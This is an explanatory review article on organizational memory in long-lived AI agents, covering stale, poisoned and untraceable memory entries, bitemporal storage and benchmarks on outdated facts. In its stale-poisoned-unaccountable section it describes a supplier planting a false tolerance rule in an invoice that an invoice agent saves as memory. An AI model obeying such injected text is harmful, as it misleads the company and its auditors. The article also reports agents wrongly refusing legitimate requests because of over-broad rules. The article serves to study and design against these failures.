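# Stale, poisoned and unaccountable organizational memory in long-lived AI agents

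## Organizational memory and how AI agents come to hold it

Organizational memory is stored knowledge of how an organization works and what it has decided, available to people who were not there at the time. It includes written rules and procedures, files on past cases, and the working habits that new employees pick up from colleagues. Companies now hand part of this memory to AI agents, which are systems that use a large language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database or an accounting program. A long-lived agent is one whose behaviour depends on information from earlier sessions. It can apply a rule in October that it picked up in March, and later agents and new staff can inherit that rule.

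Persistent memory creates problems that an agent without it does not have. The agent may keep applying a rule that the company has dropped. An outsider may insert a false rule. And it may be impossible to find out where a rule came from.

### Where organizations keep what they know

The standard account comes from an article that James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson published in 1991. Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, call it the seminal work on the subject and put the number of articles citing it at more than 300. Walsh and Ungson defined organizational memory, at its most basic, as information from an organization's past that "can be brought to bear on present decisions". They named five places where it sits, which Fiedler and Welpe (2010), in *How do organizations remember?*, list:

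- individuals, who recall what happened;
- culture, the shared way in which members see and feel about problems;
- transformations, the logic by which inputs become outputs (a purchasing procedure, say);
- structure, which reflects what the organization has learned about its environment;
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace.

Some scholars doubted that an organization can remember, and Argyris and Schön held in 1978 that organizational memory is only a metaphor. Evidence was also thin for a long time. Fiedler and Welpe's survey of 122 respondents from multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe was among the first quantitative tests. Firms with more standardized procedures had better organizational memory, and codification, the practice of writing knowledge down and storing it in databases, accounted for all of that link, though one survey cannot establish cause. Codified knowledge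 is also the part of organizational memory that a company can give to a machine.

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) examines why such memory goes wrong even when people are careful with it. Levitt and March describe organizations as learning by turning inferences about their past into routines, defined broadly to include rules, forms, conventions, technologies and beliefs. Much of the value of routines is that they outlast the people who made them, but they preserve "the lessons, but not the history". For example, a new clerk learns that small price differences on an invoice go through, but may never hear that the limit was set because checking cost more than the difference was worth. If checking later becomes cheap, the clerk can't tell from the rule that the reason for it no longer holds.

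Levitt and March also observed that people most easily recall routines they have used recently or often, or that belong to their own part of the organization. Computers make retrieval more reliable, but Levitt and March call this a mixed blessing because expert systems lose the "casual validity checking" that happens when people ask around. They had 1980s software in mind, and the point seems stronger for an agent that fetches a rule in a second and never mentions it to the colleague who knows it is out of date. Their "competency trap" applies to agents too. An organization gets decent results from an inferior procedure, so it keeps practising that procedure and never gains enough experience with the better one to make switching worthwhile. An agent that saves whatever worked last time could easily do the same.

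### How an agent remembers when its model does not change

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets in training. Ordinary use does not change them. The model works from those weights and the text in its context window, the limited span of text it can process at once. When a session ends, that text is gone. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for a service companies use to run Claude agents, states that each session starts with a fresh context by default.

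Memory therefore has to be kept outside the model, in a memory store. This is a set of files, a database or a graph that holds memory entries, which are individual items the agent can retrieve later. In Anthropic's service, the store is a folder of text documents. At the start of a session, the software attaches the folder and adds a note to the agent's standing instructions giving its location and describing its contents. The agent opens and edits the documents with the same tools it uses for any other file. An entry can hold up to 100 kilobytes and a store up to 2,000 entries, and a session can have eight stores attached. The next session uses the same model with the same weights, but the agent behaves differently because the files in the folder have changed.

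Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, compresses the arrangement into two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$, and the function $R$ retrieves the relevant part of memory $M_t$. The model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, turns the input, the retrieved entries and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. Then $U$ updates the memory using the action, the environment's response $o_t$ and any signal of success or failure $r_t$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed, so all the learning happens in $M$. Memory influences the agent's actions, which in turn influence what it stores, and this is why Du warns that a single bad write can pollute many later steps.

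### Write, retrieve, use: an invoice agent

Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and four colleagues at SAP Signavio, SAP's business process software unit, give an example from purchasing in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026). An agent checks each supplier's invoice against the purchase order. When the prices differ, it must post the invoice anyway, send it to a procurement specialist, or ask for a compliance review.

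The facts the agent needs are spread across several company documents. An operating procedure allows price deviations below EUR 250 for preferred suppliers. A procurement policy requires every deviation on medical equipment to go to compliance, whatever the amount. A manual lists where the purchasing system stores supplier risk ratings, and an internal help article explains that in one subsidiary the responsible specialist depends on the plant, not the product. Then the company lowers the limit from EUR 250 to EUR 100, and every agent that relies on the old figure has to change its behaviour.

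Information passes through three steps before it reaches a decision. The first is to **write** it, as when somebody loads a procedure into the store or the agent saves a note after a specialist corrects it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits this step in two. The system first forms a candidate entry from the raw material of a session, then fits it into the existing entries, which may mean merging duplicates, settling conflicts or dropping something. A person or program has to judge what is worth keeping. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) formulates the test as keeping an item only if its value minus its cost exceeds a threshold, but concedes that the costs come immediately and the value shows only later.

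To **retrieve** an entry is to bring it back into the model's context. If a preferred supplier's invoice is EUR 180 above the order, the agent should retrieve the tolerance rule, any rule specific to that supplier, the compliance constraint and the name of the responsible role, but not the holiday policy.

Finally, the model has to **use** what it has retrieved. If the EUR 250 entry is in its context, it posts the invoice; if the entry is EUR 100, it should send the invoice to the specialist. This outcome isn't guaranteed because, as Kirchdorfer and colleagues point out, a memory of this kind gives the agent context but does not formally constrain it. *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports that an agent on a software project proposed building a subsystem that already existed in three consecutive sessions, even though the subsystem's design documents were in its context each time.

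### Kinds of memory and kinds of store

Most of the vocabulary for agent memory comes from the CoALA framework (*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, 2023), which took it from psychology. Working memory is whatever the context window currently holds. Long-term memory has three types. *Episodic* memory holds particular events, such as the specialist at plant B approving a EUR 140 difference on 3 March. *Semantic* memory holds facts and rules without the events they were learned from, such as "accept deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers". *Procedural* memory holds methods, such as a saved script for posting an invoice.

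Facts and experiences should age differently. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fact should stand until newer evidence replaces it, while an experience should fade unless it develops into a lasting pattern. CoALA names the two types but puts both in long-term memory, with no difference in how they update or decay. In the invoice case, a store that lets every entry fade with age might lose the rule about medical equipment because such invoices are rare. After the limit changes, the EUR 250 rule is wrong, while the record of the 3 March approval is still true but is now a bad precedent.

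Entries also move between types. Consolidation merges or summarizes several entries into a new one, called a derived entry. For example, an agent might condense hundreds of approvals into "small deviations from this supplier are fine". Du considers consolidation the weakest part of current systems, because it depends either on rules that developers write by hand or on periodic summaries by a language model, and both are fragile and hard to validate. Companies can nonetheless buy systems that consolidate memory. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the entries.

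Plain text files are the simplest way to store entries, and anyone with access can read and correct them. A vector database suits larger collections. It turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places texts of similar meaning close together, and then retrieves the entries nearest to the query. Du notes that this answers "what's most similar?" and not "what caused what?". Kirchdorfer and colleagues add that two subsidiaries may have near-identical invoice rules, and similarity of wording cannot establish which one applies. A knowledge graph stores facts as typed links between things (supplier, *has limit*, amount), so it can answer precise questions and attach a period of validity to each fact, but somebody must design and maintain the scheme of links. Many systems combine several kinds of storage.

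*Agent Memory* (2026), a study of how memory systems perform, found that reducing a history to single facts means each later query needs much less processing, but building the store takes orders of magnitude more model processing. Graphs improve retrieval of relationships but multiply the storage needed.

Sources disagree about whether a knowledge graph is worth adding to an agent's memory. Tzitzikas and colleagues, who spoke at a Huawei-supported summit in Crete in November 2026, see graphs as a layer that adds structure and reliability to a mixed store, not as a complete memory. Helwig chose to use a single database file with keyword and vector search instead. Every failure in that project came from some part of the machinery that was "quietly wrong", and none came from the data model being too simple. But this was one project with one agent, where nobody needs to know which subsidiary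 a rule belongs to. Tzitzikas and colleagues have large companies in mind, but many of them work on knowledge graphs for a living. Neither side has tested memory with a graph against memory without one.

### Memory, training, context and search

People often confuse agent memory with three other things, one of which is training. A model can hold facts in its weights, and some researchers write new memories there, but nobody can open a weight file and change EUR 250 to EUR 100. Hu and colleagues describe explicit, separate units stored outside the weights as the most common form of memory and the easiest to inspect and edit. Almost everything that follows about tracing or correcting an entry depends on memory taking this form.

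A long context window can't replace a store either. When a history outgrows the window, the software usually summarizes it, and then summarizes the summary. Du gives the example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its history has gone through at least three rounds of compression. By the third round, rare but critical details tend to disappear, such as a first-day instruction never to touch the production database directly. Du also cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks over several sessions, on which agents with active memory completed more than 80% of tasks and agents with only a long context completed roughly 45%.

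Agent memory is hardest to distinguish from document search, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a collection and puts them in the model's context. Agent memory often runs on the same software. According to Hu and colleagues, the traditional difference is that RAG reads from a collection that someone else maintains, while an agent's memory grows out of the agent's own actions and their results. They acknowledge that the boundary has blurred, and *Agent Memory* treats agent memory as a generalization of RAG that manages changing material as well as retrieving fixed material. For an organization, it probably matters more who can change what is stored. If only the finance department can change the procedure, finance is responsible for a wrong limit, but an agent that can save its own version creates a second limit that nobody may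 know about.

### The SAP Signavio design and its test

Kirchdorfer and colleagues want all of a company's agents to share one memory. They argue that if each agent has its own instructions and search set-up, departments end up duplicating rules and updating them inconsistently. Their design breaks every source document into "process atoms", each holding exactly one rule. An atom has a name, a reference to its source, and a three-part content field that states when the rule applies, what it requires, and why it exists. The last part responds directly, if modestly, to Levitt and March, since it stores some of the history along with the lesson. Tags link each atom to a department, process or type of document.

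New knowledge enters in two stages. Software extracts candidate atoms from a document, and a component named the Global Curator checks each one for quality and for duplication or conflict with existing memory. A human expert then accepts, edits or rejects the proposed changes. When an agent starts a task, it sends a description of the situation to a retriever, which filters atoms by tag, selects among them by meaning, and returns the smallest sufficient set. Under the requirements, every atom must also have an owner, the person or office that must approve, review and correct it. Changing EUR 250 to EUR 100 would then take a single edit that reaches every agent.

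The experiment was much narrower than this. It tested an agent that helps employees create purchase requisitions, the internal requests that come before an order; the invoice agent is only an illustration. The researchers wrote nine PDF documents for an imaginary company, five on procurement and four on unrelated matters, and included 11 rules in them. They also wrote 10 employee requests, for which the agent had to either create the correct requisition or refuse because a rule forbade it. Two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each handled every request four times in each of three set-ups. The share of runs with the right outcome was as follows.

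| Agent's access to company knowledge | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Document search (RAG) | 70% | 80% |
| Organizational memory | 88% | 95% |

With document search, the agent created a requisition for notebooks without a cost center, which the company requires on every requisition. The search missed that rule because it was in a finance policy whose wording has nothing to do with notebooks. The memory agent found the rule because its retriever also looked for rules that apply to everything. Its own mistakes mostly came from applying rules too broadly. It sometimes refused a legitimate request because the extraction software had given one atom too broad a scope when writing it to memory much earlier.

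Each figure in the table rests on 40 runs over only ten different requests, so the advantage of memory over document search is about seven runs for GPT-4.1 and six for Claude. The same people wrote the rules, the requests and the answer key. The document search was also fairly basic, returning five passages of about 600 characters. The paper left out the option of giving the agent all nine documents, on the ground that no large company could work that way. That is a fair point about large companies, but it leaves open whether the memory beat document search or only short excerpts. The result is decent evidence that an agent needs the company's rules, and that a similarity search can easily miss rules that apply generally. No rule changed during the test, so it doesn't show what happens when the limit drops to EUR 100.

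### What companies run in 2026, and for how long

Commercial products have moved ahead of such tests. In April 2026 Anthropic released memory for its Managed Agents service as a public beta. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents share, with different permissions. For example, a company-wide store might be read-only while each user's store accepts changes. A log records which agent and session made each change, and developers can restore earlier versions. Early users include Netflix, Rakuten and Wisedocs. Netflix's agents carry over corrections that a person makes mid-conversation, a kind of knowledge that Walsh and Ungson would have located in individuals' memories. Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, and Wisedocs reports verifying documents 30% faster. These customer figures come from a product announcement that gives no method or baseline,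 so they are better evidence that companies use the feature than of how well it works.

None of these systems has run for long. Helwig believes the coding project described above is the first to measure its memory continuously over months of production use. A single series of Claude Code sessions has worked since January 2026 on a program of about 633,000 lines, and by the end of August its memory held 389 curated files. Measurement began only in July. In those two months the scripts that maintain the memory ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times, with 84 of the failures in the first three weeks. The decline is encouraging, but the count covers only software faults such as text-encoding errors and locked databases. A script that saves a false statement without error counts as a success. Helwig also acknowledges that the report covers one project, has no comparison group, and comes from the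 people and the agent who built the system.

Longer histories exist only in simulation. Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, ran agents through a simulated year at an invented IT company to see whether goals and documents stayed coherent. Any claim about an agent's memory after five or ten years is therefore an extrapolation from months of real use or from simulated time.

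### Stale, poisoned and unaccountable entries

A memory entry is *stale* when its content is out of date but people or agents still treat it as current. It is *poisoned* when someone put it in the store to mislead later decisions. It is *unaccountable* when nobody can establish where it came from or who must correct it.

A single entry can be stale, poisoned and unaccountable at once. Suppose that in February the invoice agent's store holds a genuine rule to accept deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers. A supplier without that status adds a line to an invoice stating that the tolerance now covers all suppliers. The agent mistakes the line for an instruction (a prompt injection) and saves it. Anthropic warns developers about this sequence, because stores accept changes by default and later sessions read the planted text as trusted memory. In April a consolidation run merges the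 two entries into one, "accept deviations below EUR 250", and drops both sources. In June the company lowers the limit to EUR 100. Finance corrects the official procedure but does not know that the derived entry exists.

In October an auditor asks why the agent paid that supplier EUR 180 too much. The amount in the entry is stale and its scope is poisoned, but the entry lists no source or owner, so the auditor cannot tell which part went wrong when. Changing 250 to 100 would leave the supplier's forgery in force for smaller sums, while restoring the words "preferred suppliers" would leave the old limit in place. Neither repair would reveal the other payments the agent made based on the same entry.

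## What makes a memory stale, and why models still use it

A memory entry can go stale without being edited, because the thing it describes can change. For example, the entry "Accept deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers" becomes stale when the company lowers the limit, even though its text stays the same. Nobody can therefore tell whether an entry is stale from its text alone, without comparing it with the current state of its subject.

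A good search can still return a stale memory. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaves a team with a correct travel itinerary in its memory and returns after its colleagues have changed the hotel. The search will find the itinerary because it is relevant to the trip and accurately records the original booking, but the agent should no longer act on it.

A stale entry was once true, whereas one that was always false is an error or a forgery. If software misread EUR 250 as EUR 2,500 when it loaded the procedure, someone has to check every payment the agent made under that entry. If a true entry went stale, only the payments made after the change are in doubt.

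Old entries may also be valid. The rule that sends deviations on medical equipment to compliance could be ten years old and still apply. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) include such cases in their benchmark in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* and call them "anti-traps". The early decision still stands, and only a system that discards old entries too readily gets the answer wrong.

An entry can also describe the past correctly. "The limit was EUR 250 until 1 March" stays true however often the limit changes, and the company needs it to judge a payment from February. A newer entry has superseded the old limit, or replaced it on the same matter, but the old limit isn't stale as long as nobody takes it for the present rule. An entry can also be stale without being superseded. If plant B closes and nobody writes down who now handles its invoices, the entry naming plant B's specialist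 is stale.

### The two dates every entry needs

Now suppose the limit falls to EUR 100 on 1 March, but the store doesn't record the change until 20 March. On 10 March a preferred supplier sends an invoice EUR 180 above the order, and the agent pays it. An auditor judging that payment has to know both when the new limit took effect and when the store recorded it.

Database designers have long kept these two dates apart. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines *valid time* as the period in which a fact was true in the real world, and *transaction time* as the period in which the database held it. Each period has a start and an end, so a full entry carries four timestamps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends all four for long-lived agents, along with the rule that new entries never overwrite old ones. If the EUR 250 limit took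 effect and entered the store on 1 January, the store should look like this after the correction:

| Entry | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Superseded in the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit is EUR 250 | 1 January | open | 1 January | 20 March |
| Limit is EUR 250 | 1 January | 1 March | 20 March | no |
| Limit is EUR 100 | 1 March | open | 20 March | no |

The top row preserves what the store held before the correction. On 10 March, the store could return only EUR 250 as that day's limit. From 20 March, it returns EUR 100 for the same day. So the payment broke the rule then in force, although the agent applied the only rule it had. The fault lies in the 19-day delay in updating the store.

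An auditor with only one of the dates would get this wrong. If the store kept only 20 March, the new limit would seem to start then, and the payment would look proper. If it kept only 1 March, the agent would seem to have ignored a rule it had access to. With both dates, the company can also list the other payments to review, those from 1 to 20 March with a difference between EUR 100 and EUR 250.

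The store may also record a change before it takes effect. If finance announces on 15 February that the limit will fall on 1 March, the newest entry does not apply for two weeks. Trusting the latest entry works only if facts reach the store in the order in which they become true.

Models can make this mistake, and Hu and Ramachandran (2026) found in *The Memory Trust Gap* that larger ones may be more prone to it. They gave four sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a prompt with a current value from an authoritative source (a calendar that says Room B) and a memory note with an outdated one (Room A). The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note, but it followed the note every time in the strongest version of the test, which made the note look newer than the calendar. The size of the date gap hardly mattered, and one day was enough. The larger models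 were misled because they read the dates correctly. An agent could easily create the same problem for itself by finding an old procedure on 25 March and saving "limit is EUR 250" under that day's date.

### Explicit, implicit and propagated conflict

A store can detect some staleness by looking for contradictions. *TOKI* (2026) gives a precise test. Write each fact as a subject $s$, an attribute $p$, a value $o$ and a period of validity $V$. Two facts contradict when

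$$s_1 = s_2,\quad p_1 = p_2,\quad o_1 \neq o_2,\quad V_1 \cap V_2 \neq \emptyset$$

Under *TOKI*'s test, a EUR 250 limit that ends on 1 March does not conflict with a EUR 100 limit that starts that day, but two limits with open end dates do, because they overlap. The test assumes that an attribute has one value at a time, which is not always true. *TOKI*'s own example is a patient on penicillin and then on amoxicillin, but the patient might well be taking both, and a company can have many preferred suppliers at once.

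The easiest case is an **explicit conflict**. For example, Finance circulates a memo lowering the limit from EUR 250 to EUR 100. The memo includes the old value, so the store only has to find the matching entry and close it.

In an **implicit conflict about the same attribute**, the new information gives a different value without mentioning the old one. For example, a training note tells new specialists at plant B to expect every price difference above EUR 100. The note doesn't announce a new limit, but it can't be true if the agent keeps posting differences of EUR 180 by itself. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this type with a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland.

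In a **propagated conflict**, a change in one attribute undermines an entry about another. For example, if a supplier loses its preferred status after a risk review, the agent's entry "post this supplier's invoices if the difference is below EUR 250" no longer holds, even though the review contains nothing about invoices. Chao and colleagues give the everyday example of a user who cycles to work and then breaks a leg.

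They define both implicit types by two conditions. The new observation $m_n$, together with background knowledge $K$, must rule out the old value $v_o$ of some attribute $a$:

$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

Also, no later statement may deny or correct the old value outright. Much of the difficulty is in $K$. To connect the risk review with the invoice entry, software needs the fact that the higher tolerance depends on preferred status. The *TOKI* test would not detect the conflict, because a risk rating and an invoice rule are different attributes.

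*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder indirect changes are for memory systems to handle, using invented histories of business travel, shopping and degree planning. In one history, an employee has three foreign trips on file, then someone cancels a hotel abroad and books one in the employee's home country. The number of foreign trips is now two, although the new booking mentions only a hotel. Four memory systems answered the same questions at several points as each history grew. When a system had been correct before a change, it was also correct afterwards 82.4% of the time if a new event stated the new answer, but only 41.1% of the time if the answer followed from other facts. The figures are rough because they rest on 106 changes, but the gap is large. Many company records depend on other facts in this way, such as who may approve what or which budgets still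 have money in them.

### What the STALE benchmark found

Chao and colleagues built STALE to test the two implicit types. It has 400 scenarios, half of each type. Language models wrote them and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each scenario places an old statement and a later one that invalidates it in a long series of conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them about unrelated matters. The model then answers three questions, each in a separate call:

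- a direct question: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- a question that presupposes the old fact: since the user rides every day, can you draw up a maintenance plan?
- an open request that mentions neither fact: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the systems. The researchers ran LightMem, a memory system, with GPT-4o-mini as its model.

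| System | Same attribute: direct | Presupposed | Open | Propagated: direct | Presupposed | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |

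Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model, and only CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype for repairing memory, scored higher overall. Gemini was right 92% of the time on same-attribute conflicts when asked directly whether an old fact still held, but 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. It could usually tell that the fact was out of date, but usually didn't object when someone assumed it was current. Employees often ask questions that assume an old fact ("since the tolerance is EUR 250, can you post this one?"), especially when they haven't heard that it changed.

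The benchmark itself may cause part of that drop. The presupposing question comes after the new evidence, so a model could reasonably take it as a further update, for example that the leg has healed. Some propagated conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland later mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat, and the model is expected to infer that they have moved away, although a holiday would explain these details equally well. These doubts make the exact percentages less reliable, but they hardly explain why most systems scored below 5% on presupposing questions.

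Open requests are also difficult because an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had GPT-5.5 look for the outdated assumption in draft answers to STALE questions. It found 88% of them in answers to direct questions and all of them where the question presupposed the old fact, but only 38% in answers to open requests. An agent could schedule next month's payments as if small differences will go through, without writing "EUR 250" anywhere a reviewer could spot it.

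Chao and colleagues found that for direct and presupposing questions, the new evidence was among the 20 entries LightMem retrieved in 77.5% of cases. Even then, LightMem failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the presupposing ones. The old evidence usually ranked first, as one would expect from a search by similarity, since a question about cycling resembles the old remark about cycling more than it resembles a remark about a broken leg.

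The problem began earlier, at the write step, when LightMem received the new evidence and looked up three related entries to see whether any needed changing. The old evidence was among them in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. It then kept both versions with nothing to indicate which was current.

**Newer models.** Sun and He ran Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios with ordinary retrieval. It scored 37.5% or 39.5% overall, depending on the grading model. On presupposing questions, it scored about 21% and 13% for the two types of conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the entire history in its context, whereas Claude worked from a short selection that contained both the old and the new statement in only 58% of scenarios, so these scores don't show that Claude is the weaker model.

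Xiong and colleagues turned the propagated half of STALE into episodes in which an agent rejoins a team. With their simplest memory policy, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on that half in the original test, so the new set-up probably accounts for some of the smaller Flash model's lead. STALE scores are therefore hard to interpret without details of the set-up. Neither paper tests the strongest models of late 2026.

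### When the model sees both versions

A simpler experiment isolates the last step, when a model already has the right fact in its prompt and only has to use it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) took 74 questions from a benchmark of numbered statements, in which a higher-numbered statement overrides a lower-numbered one on the same subject. It tested each question with two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other was the same, except that the obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements. The prompt explicitly stated the numbering rule.

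Both models answered every question correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the obsolete statement was also present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 new errors gave the obsolete value. The two sets of statements were the same size, so a longer prompt can't be the cause.

World knowledge might explain why models give the old value. The benchmark's updates are fictional, and the values they replace are often true. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training rather than on the older entry. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. In a company, world knowledge could matter for some facts and not others, because no model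 has learned a firm's private tolerance limit in training, but it may well have learned last year's tax rate.

Hu and Ramachandran also tested unfamiliar facts, about things like meeting rooms, by putting the outdated and correct values side by side in memory. The two smaller Qwen3 models chose the outdated value half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did. This suggests that world knowledge caused some of the errors in the obsolete-fact experiment, at least for the bigger model.

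Fan and colleagues also used values that a model could not know beforehand, and they stated every dependency outright so models did not have to infer any. Even so, GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the models given the full history in context, scored 27.7%. But the researchers designed each scenario so that at least one simple reading strategy would fail, and they used small or inexpensive models with reasoning switched off. On LongMemEval, a more ordinary memory benchmark, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash all the evidence it needed, and it got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judges from two model families agreed that 16 of those errors, about 5% of all the questions, came from using an outdated or incomplete state. That rate may be closer to what happens in everyday use.

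*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the questions, because both versions name the athlete and match the question about equally well. Murshed then compared two memory policies that always ranked the same entry first and differed only in whether old versions appeared below it. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 32.7% with them. Without any memory, it knew only 8.8% of the current answers, so recall from training doesn't explain its high score. It may have known some of the old values, but Murshed didn't check this.

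These statements carried no dates, though, so a reader who sees that a cyclist rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and also for TotalEnergies has no sound way to choose between them. When Murshed displayed the year beside each statement, the score with old versions present rose from 32.7% to 98.3%. Much of the model's apparent poor judgement came from missing information, and a date takes little space to store.

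Memory products do not always pass on whether a fact is still valid. Murshed found that Mem0, a widely used memory system, returns no validity dates. Graphiti, another memory system, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks. That search ranked the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% after Murshed changed it to use the marks.

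### Whether better models or longer contexts are enough

Many of these tests used small models, so staleness may fade as models improve. The evidence mostly supports this for explicit updates. *MoM* (2026) reports that replacing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 35-billion-parameter one, while keeping the same store, cut outdated answers to single-step questions from 37.5% to 3.1%. Qwen3-14B was far less affected by obsolete facts than Qwen2.5-7B, and dates nearly closed the gap in Murshed's comparison.

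The benchmark behind the obsolete-fact experiment also makes models look worse than they are. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program that keeps the newest statement on each matter. It answered 94% of the single-step questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90%. They also found that for 67 of the 800 questions, the official answer depends on a statement that the list later overwrites, so a system that follows the rules loses the point. (Only seven of those are single-step questions, and both of the Qwen models scored 100% without the obsolete statement, so faulty answers don't explain the drop that Poikarayil and colleagues measured.)

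The case for longer contexts is weaker. Poikarayil and colleagues found that a small model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as they raised the retrieved evidence from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the newest statement was always included. Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, again with reasoning switched off. The model answered 79.8% of the questions correctly when given the whole history and 96.0% when given only the events that bear on the answer. It lost those 16 points when it had to find the relevant events and set aside the obsolete ones itself. The full history still beat all four memory systems, which scored between 30% and 48%, so a company that can fit its history into the context may be better off doing so.

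Better reading doesn't help when the store holds only the outdated version, as in the invoice example on 10 March. Hu and Ramachandran also tested this situation. When the task depended on a stored fact that nothing contradicted, models of every size followed the outdated value between 92% and 100% of the time.

*The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) found the same in agents that inherit notes from other agents. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters solved about 85% of the tasks without a note, but only about 10% when they inherited outdated information and nothing to contradict it. They resisted outdated notes when they also had a correct one, but only because they could compare the two; they didn't redo the work to check. A stronger model might open the official procedure before it pays an invoice. Hu and Ramachandran supplied all their information as fixed text, so their results don't show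 how often a model would do that if it could.

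## How agents act on outdated instructions they inherit

People can catch a wrong answer before they rely on it, but an agent with tools may already have made a payment before anyone looks. Checking the source of every inherited memory entry before acting takes time and money, so in practice the agent has to choose which entries to check.

### A withdrawn ban that agents kept obeying

Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested how well agents make that choice. Each model played an agent at a company with declining results and inherited six one-line memory entries, each linked to an archived source document. One entry describes a targeted discount. It mentions some positive evidence, a loss of customers and a ban on using the discount again. Events then unfold as follows:

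- On day 31, the source document reports the loss and imposes the ban.
- On day 68, a newer document withdraws the ban, but nobody updates the entry.
- On day 76, the agent may open the sources of two of its six entries.
- On day 79, a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent picks one of five actions.

If the agent opens the source of the discount entry, the archive returns both the original document and the newer one, so the agent can discover the change with a single check. In other episodes the ban was still in force, and the agent could not tell which situation it was in when it chose what to check.

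Six Claude and GPT models opened the source of the discount entry in only 20.1% of episodes. In the 150 episodes where the ban had ended, they still passed over the discount 116 times. They made the decision that the newer document supports in all 32 episodes where they had opened the source, but in only 2 of the 118 where they had not.

The entry's wording made a large difference. When Nakayashiki removed the loss and the ban from the entry, agents opened its source 66.9% of the time. Agents may treat a firm rule as settled and see little reason to check it, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

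Nakayashiki then reassigned one of the agent's two checks to the discount entry. Decisions in line with the newer document rose from 34 to 145 of 150. Where the ban was still in force, the same change made almost no difference. The experiment measures how much the agents' poor choice of checks hurt their decisions. A company couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing in advance which entry is stale.

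The result also held in a procurement version, in which an entry warns against a cheap supplier with unreliable deliveries and two later quarters of delivery data lift the warning. A mistake about a contract deadline weakened the first procurement run. In the corrected run, agents made the right decision in 36 of 150 episodes when they chose their own checks and in 146 when one check was assigned to the supplier entry. With the same change, ten other models from ten organizations improved from 92 to 247 right decisions out of 250. Individual models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, opened the supplier entry's source every time in the corrected run.

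The failure also depends on how many checks the agent has. In the discount scenario, agents opened the critical source in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Allowing more checks would therefore solve the problem in a store of six entries, where four checks cover two thirds of the store. This is impractical for the Anthropic stores described earlier, which can hold 2,000 entries each, because checking the same share of a full store would mean opening more than 1,300 entries before paying an invoice.

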